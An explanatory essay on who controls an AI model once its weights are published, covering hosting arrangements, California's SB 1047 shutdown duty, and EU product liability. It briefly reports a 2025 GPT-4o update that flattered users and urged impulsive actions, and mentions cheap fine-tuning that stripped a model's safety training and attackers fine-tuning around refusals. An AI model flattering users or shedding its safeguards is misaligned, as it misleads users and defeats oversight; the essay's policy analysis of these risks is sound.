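# Who controls an AI model after its weights are released

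## What a developer keeps and loses when weights are released

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model through an app or an API can monitor how people use it, change it and switch it off. If the company publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy, alter and run them. Laws on AI place duties on a model's "developer" or "provider", or on whoever "controls" it, and for a published model it is often hard to say who that is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, found it unclear who should be held responsible when somebody modifies a published model for a harmful purpose and harm results. It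 also estimated that the best published models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the question also applies to capable, recent models.

### Terms and parties

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and some attach restrictive conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes licences for weights as increasingly customised, with some limiting commercial use or the training of competing models.

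Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, costs far less than the original training. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of one of Meta's larger Llama 2 models for under $200 of computing. Computing is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Legislators treat the total used in training as a rough proxy for a model's capability. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

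OpenAI, which trained gpt-oss-120b and published its weights in August 2025, is the model's developer. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, is a download site. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is a host because it runs the model for its own customers. A company that fine-tunes the weights on its own documents is a modifier, and the changed version is a derivative. Users are the people who put questions to any of these copies. The roles can overlap. Hugging Face is also a host, since it runs the model for visitors who don't want to download it, and someone who fine-tunes a copy at home is both a modifier and a user.

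Here, "developer" means the party that first trained the model, except where a statute defines it differently. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts a model. The distinction matters because an open-weight model often passes between many parties. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains in which successive parties modify and redistribute a model, often across several jurisdictions, and in which it becomes harder to work out who is accountable for a harm.

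### Four ways to give access

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their code and data. To determine who controls a model, it is more useful to ask whose machines hold the weights, and there are four main answers.

According to Toh and Jain, a developer that runs the model itself can monitor and rate-limit usage, spot anomalies, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can also check who its customers are before it serves them. It can do all of this because every request passes through its machines.

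A developer may privately give a copy of its model to a cloud partner, which runs it under contract. The developer can then have little access to that copy. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for this purpose, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and outputs, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

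A developer can still influence how its model is used when another company hosts it. Anthropic made human review a condition of access to two of its models on Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, AWS staff may review them, and Anthropic receives none of them. Anthropic decides which customers can be exempted from the retention rule. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told customers to switch on a setting that let it share their data with the developer, but AWS now describes that setting as a legacy one and does not share the data. AWS can also suspend a customer who breaks its terms or ignores its questions, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

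The developer and the host also share control over when a model is retired on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, AWS gives six months' notice before retiring most models, and its end dates may differ from the developer's. After the end date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. For one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS follows OpenAI's timetable instead. Contracts therefore determine how the developer and host divide power, and the division can differ between models in the same catalogue.

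The company that bills for a model may not be the one that hosts it. Claude models sold through Microsoft's Foundry service run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and support site. In terms of control, this is Anthropic's own service, resold by Microsoft.

The weights may also stay closed but sit on a customer's machines. The nearest public example is Anthropic's deployment of its models on the US government's classified networks, which Amodei (2026) described in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk, saying it was interfering in how the military could use the technology. In April 2026, Anthropic argued in a federal appeals court that after deployment it has no visibility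 into the model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, reported from the same brief that the company no longer has any access, and that the government claims the company can control military use.

This account is plausible, although Anthropic gave it as a litigant and had every reason to describe its own power as small. A developer that cannot reach a network cannot watch or stop a program running there, whatever its contract allows. The customer would have to install any update and could decline to.

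Developers lose the most control when they let the public download the weights. OpenAI says that it does not receive the data users send to gpt-oss models they run themselves, and that it does not offer support for these set-ups. Anyone can report output that breaks its usage policy, but the only channel listed on its help page is a web form. A developer can publish content filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues say that a user who has the weights can trivially disable the filters.

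A host that serves an open-weight model has the powers of an operator, but only over its own service, and it might not use them in the same way. AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's other models for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but exempts the gpt-oss models. AWS gives no reason for the exemption. One plausible reason is that a developer has little leverage to impose conditions on a host that could download the files anyway.

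| | Developer's own service | Cloud partner's service | Closed weights on a customer's machines | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can observe use? | The developer | The host; the developer only if the contract allows it | The customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can refuse a user? | The developer | The host, partly on the developer's conditions | The customer; the developer can decline to supply it | Each host, for its own service; nobody for copies already out |
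| Who can update the model? | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer supplies the new version and the host installs it | The developer supplies it and the customer installs it | The developer can publish a new version; each holder decides whether to use it |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer | The host, sometimes at the developer's request | The customer; the developer can only stop supplying it | Download sites can remove their files; existing copies remain |
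| Who can end the licence? | The developer, under its terms | The developer and the host, under their contracts | The developer, under its contract, but the copy still runs | The licensor, if the licence allows it, but the copy still runs |

The entries for a customer's machines follow mostly from who holds the files, but a contract could change them, for instance by giving the developer's engineers a right of access.

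Some arrangements fall between these four. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the user's device holds part of the model and the developer's server holds the rest, and hardware locking, which ties a model to specific secure chips. They treat both as possible steps in a staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access and watches for problems before publishing anything. Neither is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense, because the user cannot run the whole model independently. A split model is slower, because the device and server must keep exchanging data, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Locked models need specialised hardware that many developers could not afford.

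### An update that OpenAI could undo and a release that it could not

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the chronology. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

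Casper and colleagues use this episode as their example of a reversible release. They credit "external evaluation" with finding the fault, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring and its users. If OpenAI's account is right, hosting helped the company notice the problem as well as repair it. In either case, OpenAI could make the repair without anyone else's cooperation. ChatGPT users did not have to install anything, and they could not have kept the faulty version even if they wanted to.

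By contrast, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, published in March 2026. That figure gives a sense of how quickly copies accumulate in places OpenAI cannot see. It does not measure the number of users, since one team may download the same files repeatedly and one copy may serve thousands of people.

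Suppose OpenAI had found the GPT-4o fault in gpt-oss-120b instead. It could not have changed the system prompt, because whoever runs a copy writes it. It could have published corrected weights and asked Hugging Face to take down the old ones. Bengio and colleagues regard removal from download sites as a significant barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people who hold copies adopt a fix. Products built on the model would have the flaw until the companies that make them adopted the fix.

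OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that it would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. So before release, it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful biological, chemical and cyber tasks. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability. A developer that publishes weights has to find problems before release or accept them, whereas it can fix some problems in a hosted model after launch.

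Irreversibility also benefits people who hold a copy of the weights. Unlike customers of a hosted model, they can be sure of keeping access if the developer loses interest, raises its prices or goes out of business, and they can keep sensitive data on their own machines while using the model.

### Three meanings of "control"

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Whoever operates the machine has this power over the copy running on it. Lawyers may instead mean a legal right over what other people do with the model, which comes from a licence or contract and which a court can enforce. A third kind of control is the power to decide whether to release the weights at all. OpenAI needed only the first kind to roll back GPT-4o, but it had all three, as developers of hosted models usually do,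 which is why people seldom distinguish between them.

Different parties can hold the powers to release a model, set its licence terms and control its running copies. AWS has full power over the copies of gpt-oss-120b that it runs, but it took no part in the decision to publish the model and did not write the licence. Microsoft describes a similar division for models that it hosts in its cloud catalogue, where Microsoft manages the infrastructure and each model's licence terms govern how customers may use it. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence together with a usage policy, so it keeps some legal claims against people whose copies it cannot see or stop. A developer that publishes a model with no restrictions on use keeps very little control after release.

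In June 2026, three parties each had a different power over Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from the models, and that Anthropic disabled them for everybody. The department could decide who was allowed to receive the models, although it had neither trained nor run them. Anthropic had the authority to withdraw them from its partner AWS's service, but AWS operated that service. AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The order could take effect this way because a few identifiable companies held every authorised copy.

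Theft would create the widest gap between having power over a model and having a right to it. A thief who copied closed weights would have no right to the copy but complete power over it, and could publish it against the developer's wishes. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft.

The power to release weights is also unusual because a developer can use it only once. Before publication, it is the developer's most important power, since all the others depend on it. Afterwards, the developer has nothing left to decide about those weights, and people disagree about whether it should still count as the controlling party because of an irreversible choice.

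There are four competing views on who controls a model after its weights are released. The first is that a developer controls only the copies it runs, so whoever operates a downloaded copy is responsible for it. The second is that releasing the weights is itself an act of control, and the developer remains answerable for it because nobody can reverse it. The third is that control passes to anyone who changes the model enough. The fourth is that control is divided among licensors, hosts and download sites, and each should use whatever power it still has.

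## The view that a developer controls only the copies it runs

Under this view, a developer has duties only towards the copies of its model that it can monitor, change or stop. Once other people download the weights, each of them controls a copy and takes on any duty to monitor it or shut it down. California nearly wrote part of this view into law. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a safety bill for developers of very large models, after limiting the bill's shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September because of which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley (2024). The bill's drafts show in detail how legislators tried to make duties depend on control.

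### The argument from inability

The case for the view rests on the principle that nobody should have a duty they cannot perform. Brooks (2024) applied this principle to published weights in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. Brooks, who was head of public policy at Stability AI, a company best known for its image generator, noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month. He argued that no developer could "rescind digital files held by millions of people". Download counts overstate the number of holders, as they do for gpt-oss-120b, but the argument applies even to one copy, because a developer cannot stop a copy it cannot reach.

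The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI, made a similar argument in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Once a third party downloads a model, the group wrote, "by design developers no longer have control" over it (quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). One reason people choose open weights is that their access is assured. A working off switch in every copy would remove that assurance, which is why opponents called the shutdown duty a de facto ban on open release.

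People who hold this view also distinguish between releasing a model and using it, because a developer's inability to stop a copy does not settle who should answer for it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a post from the company Answer.AI, prints a sample of a model's weights, which are just small decimal numbers, and points out that they do nothing until someone loads them into a program and runs it. The post concedes that people can use weights to do harm, but treats the distinction as critical for legislators. The California Chamber of Commerce concluded that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because the developer "could not foresee, let alone block" every use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the Chamber in its analysis of the bill.

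A developer cannot block the misuse of a copy on someone else's machine, but it can foresee some of it by testing the model before release, and even by fine-tuning it as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Brooks compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what customers write on its paper. The comparison is fair for monitoring but weaker for design, because a developer's training largely determines what a model can do, while a paper company has no influence over what people are able to write.

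In a joint letter (2024), Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, which build or distribute open software and models, proposed that each party's responsibility should depend on its ability to cause or mitigate harm. Under this principle, a developer would not have to stop copies it cannot reach. But only the developer can test or withhold the model before release, so it would bear most of the responsibility for those decisions. A developer's inability to control other people's copies is therefore a strong argument against a duty to manage them, but a much weaker one against a duty to take care before release.

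### How the shutdown duty narrowed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the legislature amended it at least nine times, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which at first meant those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Among other things, it would have required a developer to build the capability for a "full shutdown" before training began.

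The meaning of "full shutdown" changed several times. In the California Legislature's draft of 8 April, it meant stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession "of a person". The draft defined a person as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Read literally, the draft required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. A reader could also take "a person" to mean the developer who owed the duty, but the drafters did not write that.

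In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) replied on 20 May that the duty ended once a developer released the weights, and that he and his staff had "deliberately crafted" it so that open-source developers could comply. The bill then still referred to "a person". On 5 June the California Legislature replaced those words with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, meaning a large data centre that could train AI models. It also exempted any model obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately. Most open-weight licences work this way, because anyone can accept the standard terms by downloading the files. The exemption was probably necessary because the new wording covered cluster operators' machines, so the definition would otherwise have included a copy that a stranger downloaded and ran on rented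 servers.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the exemption as a response to open-source advocates, who feared that only closed models could meet the duty. The exemption did not satisfy the Chamber of Commerce, which called the exclusions needlessly hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the shutdown duty had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers and proposed a new definition. A full shutdown would mean stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the definition excluded downloaded copies, which the developer did not control. The committee also explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into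 the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text applied "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well as to its derivatives.

Senator Wiener wrote in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July to the two investment firms, that this limit had always been his intent. His May letter supports him, but the April wording also supports the people who were worried by it. It is harder to defend the critics who were still objecting to a kill switch in August, including Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the firm also known as a16z, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Brooks, writing on 23 August, attributed the shutdown duty to "earlier drafts" and focused on other parts of the bill.

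In 2025 the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending a later bill, SB 53, to have developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but the state did not bring back a shutdown mandate.

### Two tests for a developer's duties

The final bill defined the developer as whoever trained the model, regardless of who controlled it. It used control to limit only some of the developer's duties.

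The duties that were limited to what a developer controlled mostly concerned running and protecting copies. A developer had to be able to shut down the models and derivatives it controlled. It had to protect the covered model, and the derivatives it controlled, against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. It had to report any safety incident affecting them to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident.

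Other duties extended to every derivative, whoever held it:

- The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent covered models and derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and to put suitable safeguards in place before release.
- It had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could trace a derivative's actions and the resulting harms back to it.
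- It could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The bill's history partly explains why it needed two tests. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most of the requirements, and an unmodified copy could count as a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. To close the loophole, the committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. This included copies on other people's machines, so the bill needed a separate limit for duties that nobody could perform on those copies.

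Timing provides a better justification, because a developer can shut down a copy only while it controls that copy. Before release, when it still holds every copy, it can assess the model, add safeguards and decide not to release it. The bill's required safety protocol had to include tests for the risks of later modifications, so the developer would have had to consider what other people might do with the weights before releasing them. Wiener described the arrangement similarly, saying that developers of open and closed models would both have to test for extremely hazardous capabilities, but that the shutdown duty would end for copies that left the developer's possession.

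A developer's inability to control downloaded copies does not justify exempting it from reporting incidents that involve them. The 72-hour reporting period began when the developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe that one had happened, so the duty required no surveillance. Suppose a developer read in a newspaper that criminals had used a downloaded copy of its model in a cyberattack. It could not stop the copy, but it could easily write to the Attorney General. The bill apparently did not require it to do so, because the developer did not control that copy.

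Brooks objected to several of the remaining duties, arguing that open developers had too little control over downstream experiments to prevent misuse or modification, and that attributing a system's actions to its underlying model would require surveillance incompatible with open release. His point about modification is weaker against the final text, which limited that security duty to derivatives the developer controlled. He had a better case on attribution, because that duty covered all derivatives, but even there the developer only had to take reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, pointed this out in his detailed commentary, *Guide to SB 1047*, and added that reasonable care means weighing a measure's burdens against its benefits. If reliable attribution required surveillance, an open developer could have argued that such attribution was not reasonably possible, and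 a court would have had to decide whether that was right.

R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Its objection was to the "limited duty exemption", an early mechanism that the committee removed in June. In August the legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. Neither change removed the fear of liability. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' worry that liability could discourage companies like Meta from publishing weights at all, which would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own models.

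### The gap in the definition of a derivative

The definition of a derivative set the scope of the duties that covered all derivatives. The California Legislature listed four kinds in the final text: an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned within certain limits, and a copy combined with other software.

The limits on fine-tuning used both computing and cost. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the fine-tuner became its developer. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the work took no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which", in the developer's reasonable assessment, "exceeds ten million dollars". The natural reading of those words gives this grid:

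| Computing used in fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3×10^25 FLOP | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative under the fine-tuning clause | A derivative, so the original developer's wider duties extend to it |
| Above 3×10^25 FLOP | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative under the fine-tuning clause | A new covered model, and the fine-tuner is its developer |

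The fine-tuning clause had a computing limit of 3×10^25 FLOP and a cost condition of $10 million, so the price of computing determines which fine-tunes it would cover. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the price at which a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, $10 million buys 10^25 FLOP. The clause would then treat only fine-tunes that used between 10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP as derivatives. Below about 33 cents per 10^18 FLOP, it would cover nothing, because any fine-tune within the computing limit would cost less than $10 million. Mowshowitz expected the price to fall below that level by January 2027, when a state agency would have gained the power to change the computing limit.

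The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's sponsors prepared, treats any "copy of or modified version of" a covered model as a derivative. It also explains that a person who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing has no obligations. If such a version were not a derivative, neither that person nor the original developer would have had duties towards it as a separate model. That would have been a strange result for a safety bill, because cheap fine-tuning can be dangerous. The experiment on a Llama 2 model removed its safety training for under $200.

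The gap is in the official text, not just the summary. It was probably a drafting mistake. The version that the Assembly committee proposed in June had no cost condition in its fine-tuning clause, so every fine-tune of up to 3×10^25 FLOP was a derivative. According to Mowshowitz, the Appropriations Committee added the $10 million threshold in August. In the definition of a new covered model, the threshold kept people doing smaller fine-tunes from becoming developers. The drafters seem to have used the same words in the definition of a derivative, where they needed the opposite condition.

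A court might have fixed the clause by reading "the cost of which" as referring to the 3×10^25 FLOP ceiling rather than the fine-tune itself. A cheap fine-tune would then be a derivative as long as the ceiling amount of computing cost more than $10 million. This reading is grammatical, but the same words in the definition of a covered model clearly refer to the cost of the actual fine-tune, and the fix would fail once computing prices fell far enough.

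A fine-tuned copy might more plausibly count as one of the other kinds of derivative. It is not an unmodified copy, and fine-tuning alone is not a modification "unrelated to fine-tuning". But if someone fine-tunes a copy and also gives it new tools, the second change might qualify. The clause on copies combined with other software is broader. Weights do nothing without a program to run them, as the Answer.AI post explains, so almost every working copy is combined with software in some sense. The fine-tuning clause describes a fine-tuned model as "a copy of a covered model", which suggests that a fine-tuned model in a chatbot or coding tool would count. However, this reading makes the fine-tuning clause almost redundant, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect.

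Even if no clause covered a cheap fine-tune itself, the original developer would still have had duties related to it. The required testing had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, however little computing or money it used. The ban on release also applied when the covered model itself might "materially enable" a critical harm, and publishing weights that a criminal could cheaply fine-tune might meet that test. Supporters and opponents both thought the original developer would be responsible for cheap modifications. Mowshowitz wrote that it would be responsible for fine-tunes costing under $10 million, and Brooks complained that a developer would have to answer for $10 million of modification by sophisticated bad actors.

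### What "controlled" might have meant

The bill defined "person", "developer" and "model weight", but not "controlled". According to the sponsors' summary, the developer of a published model does not control copies that other people use. Wiener used "control" and "possession" as if they were interchangeable. The difference doesn't matter for a model on the developer's own servers or a free copy on a stranger's laptop, but other cases are harder.

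A developer may still have influence over a copy of its model that a cloud partner runs. AWS operates the copies on Amazon Bedrock, for example, but it revoked access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 at Anthropic's request. If "controlled" meant operating the machine, AWS would control the Bedrock copy and the developer would have no duty to shut it down. If a contractual power to have the model withdrawn were enough, the developer would control it too.

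Under the bill's rules for data centres, the operator of a computing cluster had to be able to shut down the machines that large customers used to train or run models "under the customer's control". A customer could therefore control a model on machines that someone else owned. But the rule fits a company that runs its own model on rented servers better than it fits Bedrock, where AWS is the host and customers only send requests. If the developer did not control the copy on Bedrock, that copy might not have been covered by either shutdown duty, even though somebody could easily have switched it off. For this reason, a contractual power of withdrawal should probably count as control. A developer could meet its duty by negotiating that power before it supplied the weights.

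A developer can't sensibly be said to control a stolen copy, so the shutdown duty would not extend to it. The bill instead required developers to protect against theft, and it classed the theft of a covered model's weights as a safety incident. Its definition of critical harm also included harm that a developer materially enabled through its "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. A company that stored its weights carelessly could therefore be liable for what a thief did with them, even though it had no duty to shut down the stolen copy, which would be impossible.

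A copy under a revocable licence is the reverse of the Bedrock case, because the developer can end the licence but has no cooperative host to stop the copy. The June draft's exemption covered only standard licences, which left open whether a developer would have a shutdown duty for a copy it supplied under a negotiated licence. The final text dropped the exemption and did not address licences. Under the sponsors' rule, the holder controls the copy whatever the licence allows.

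It is better not to count a right of revocation as control, partly because of the incentives. If it counted, a developer that banned dangerous uses and reserved the right to terminate the licence would have more duties than one that imposed no conditions. Lawyers would then advise companies to publish under the most permissive licence they could find. A workable definition of control would therefore have to depend on whether the developer could get the copy stopped in practice, either directly or through someone bound to follow its instructions.

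### Whether a developer could shed duties by giving up control

If duties end when control ends, a developer can avoid them by giving control away. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore have different duties. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers must maintain a shutdown capability, protect the model and report incidents for as long as it operates the model. A company that publishes its weights and stops running the model has no such duties towards the copies in circulation, even though it can't recall them. Wiener himself described the shutdown provision as "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers". Mowshowitz called it a "free pass" for open models, and warned that if the world ever needed to shut down a published model, nobody would be able to.

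The bill blocked some of the more artificial ways for a developer to avoid responsibility. The committee had already closed the loophole for copying a model to different hardware. The final text also voided any contract that shifted liability for a violation to people in exchange for access to the developer's products. A court could hold related companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery. None of these provisions would have stopped a company from openly publishing its weights, since a developer would not violate the shutdown duty by failing to stop a copy it no longer controlled.

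The duties that applied before release were the main safeguard against developers escaping their obligations by giving up control. A developer could not give up control of a covered model until it had tested it, put safeguards in place and satisfied itself that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. If a model was too dangerous to publish because nobody could recall it, the developer would have had to keep it closed. Mowshowitz made this point to critics who thought the bill would end open releases. He argued that a developer should not publish a model if it could not take reasonable care beforehand, and that existing negligence law would already penalise the company if a catastrophe followed.

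How well this works depends on how much a developer can learn in advance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had doubts. Under the bill's June text, the original developer would have remained responsible for a covered model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the computing used to train it. The committee contrasted leaked figures for GPT-4, which suggested training on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's statement that as few as 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or less than 0.000002% of the training data. The committee cautioned that the leaked figures might be unreliable, but the gap is so large that its point would hold even if they were substantially wrong. No developer can test every small modification that others might make, so one that takes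 reasonable care may still miss a dangerous modification.

After release, the bill offered little protection against a danger the developer had missed. The developer still had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, but it could not install better ones in other people's copies. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation, but penalties for breaking the safety rules applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or about $10 million for a model just above the $100 million threshold, although a court could also award damages.

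The safeguard also required the legislature to depart from the view that a developer controls only the copies it runs. It made developers responsible for unreasonable risks from every derivative, including copies they would never operate, because they had chosen to release the model. The Chamber of Commerce, which wanted liability to rest with the malicious user, had reason to remain dissatisfied after the shutdown amendment, because the amendment removed a duty developers could not perform but still held them responsible for the decision to publish.

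## The view that the decision to release is itself control

The second view holds that a developer exercises the control that matters when it chooses to publish the weights, and that it should answer for the foreseeable results of that choice even after it has lost power over the copies. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care over derivatives rested on this idea. Parts of European product law and American negligence law also support it.

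Only the developer can decide to release the weights. Downloaders choose what to do with their copies, and download sites can decline to offer the model, but only after the developer publishes it. The developer also knows that people will alter the weights, since most open licences allow it and many users want the weights for that reason. Before release, it can make the likely alterations itself and test the results, so its later inability to recall the model is a poor excuse. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill cannot stop it halfway, and therefore has reason to look before pushing. Unlike a boulder, which rolls by itself, a model does harm only if somebody uses it.

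People involved in releases do foresee misuse. Stability AI funded the image model Stable Diffusion, which was released publicly in August 2022. Two weeks before the release, on 8 August, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, asked the company's staff in a chat what would happen if someone "takes the open model without safety safeguards, generates horrible things" and attributes them to Stable Diffusion. Passos was worried about branding and suggested giving the academic version a different name. The message appears in the High Court of England and Wales' judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), which also dealt with control over downloaded models.

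### OpenAI's tests as an example of care

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b are one example of care before release. Even versions fine-tuned for harmful tasks stayed below the company's "High" threshold. OpenAI also reported that they did worse than o3, one of its closed models at the time, which was itself below the threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

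These results are good evidence that OpenAI took care but weaker evidence that the release was safe, because OpenAI chose the threshold and attackers can apply newer methods to the same weights for years. The comparison with other open models measures how much the release added to what people could already download, which matters when a court asks whether a release caused a harm.

Testing also makes it harder for a developer to claim it was unaware of a risk. OpenAI could hardly argue now that it did not foresee hostile fine-tuning. If only actual knowledge counted, developers would have a reason not to test. Negligence law largely avoids this problem because liability depends on what a reasonable developer should have foreseen.

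### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, which probably include gpt-oss-120b. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

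Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. A company could not claim for files that a criminal encrypted for ransom, and a person could not claim if their only loss was privacy.

The Directive does not mention weights. It excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and a developer might argue that a file of numbers is information. That argument is weak if the developer also supplies the code that runs the model. Once a company builds the weights into an app, the weights probably become a component, which can be any tangible or intangible item within a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the app.

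"Manufacturer's control" here means much more than the power to switch off a copy. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else. It also has control over a modification or the addition of a component if it carries out, authorises or consents to the change. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but it loses that defence if the defect was within its control and came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

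Read literally, the Directive's definition of control requires only the ability to supply an update, not to install it, so a developer that can publish corrected weights could keep control of a model for years after people downloaded it. The sponsors of SB 1047 gave "control" the opposite meaning. Under the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, however, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if it could not control whether the update was installed, for example because the owner ignored it. A developer that published a fix would therefore be in a much better position than one that could have but did not, even though the Directive creates no duty to issue updates.

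Anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, apply this rule to companies that substantially modify general-purpose models. They suggest keeping the base model so that investigators can test it separately. If the base model behaves well under standard tests, the fault probably lies in the modification or in how someone used the modified model.

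The definition of control includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises, and an open licence usually authorises them expressly. Read literally, this would give a developer that publishes under Apache 2.0 control of every fine-tune, and the developer could not blame a later defect on any of them. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. An open licence goes further by granting permission, but courts should probably still require something more specific than permission given to everyone. Otherwise the rule that treats modifiers as manufacturers would hardly ever apply to open software.

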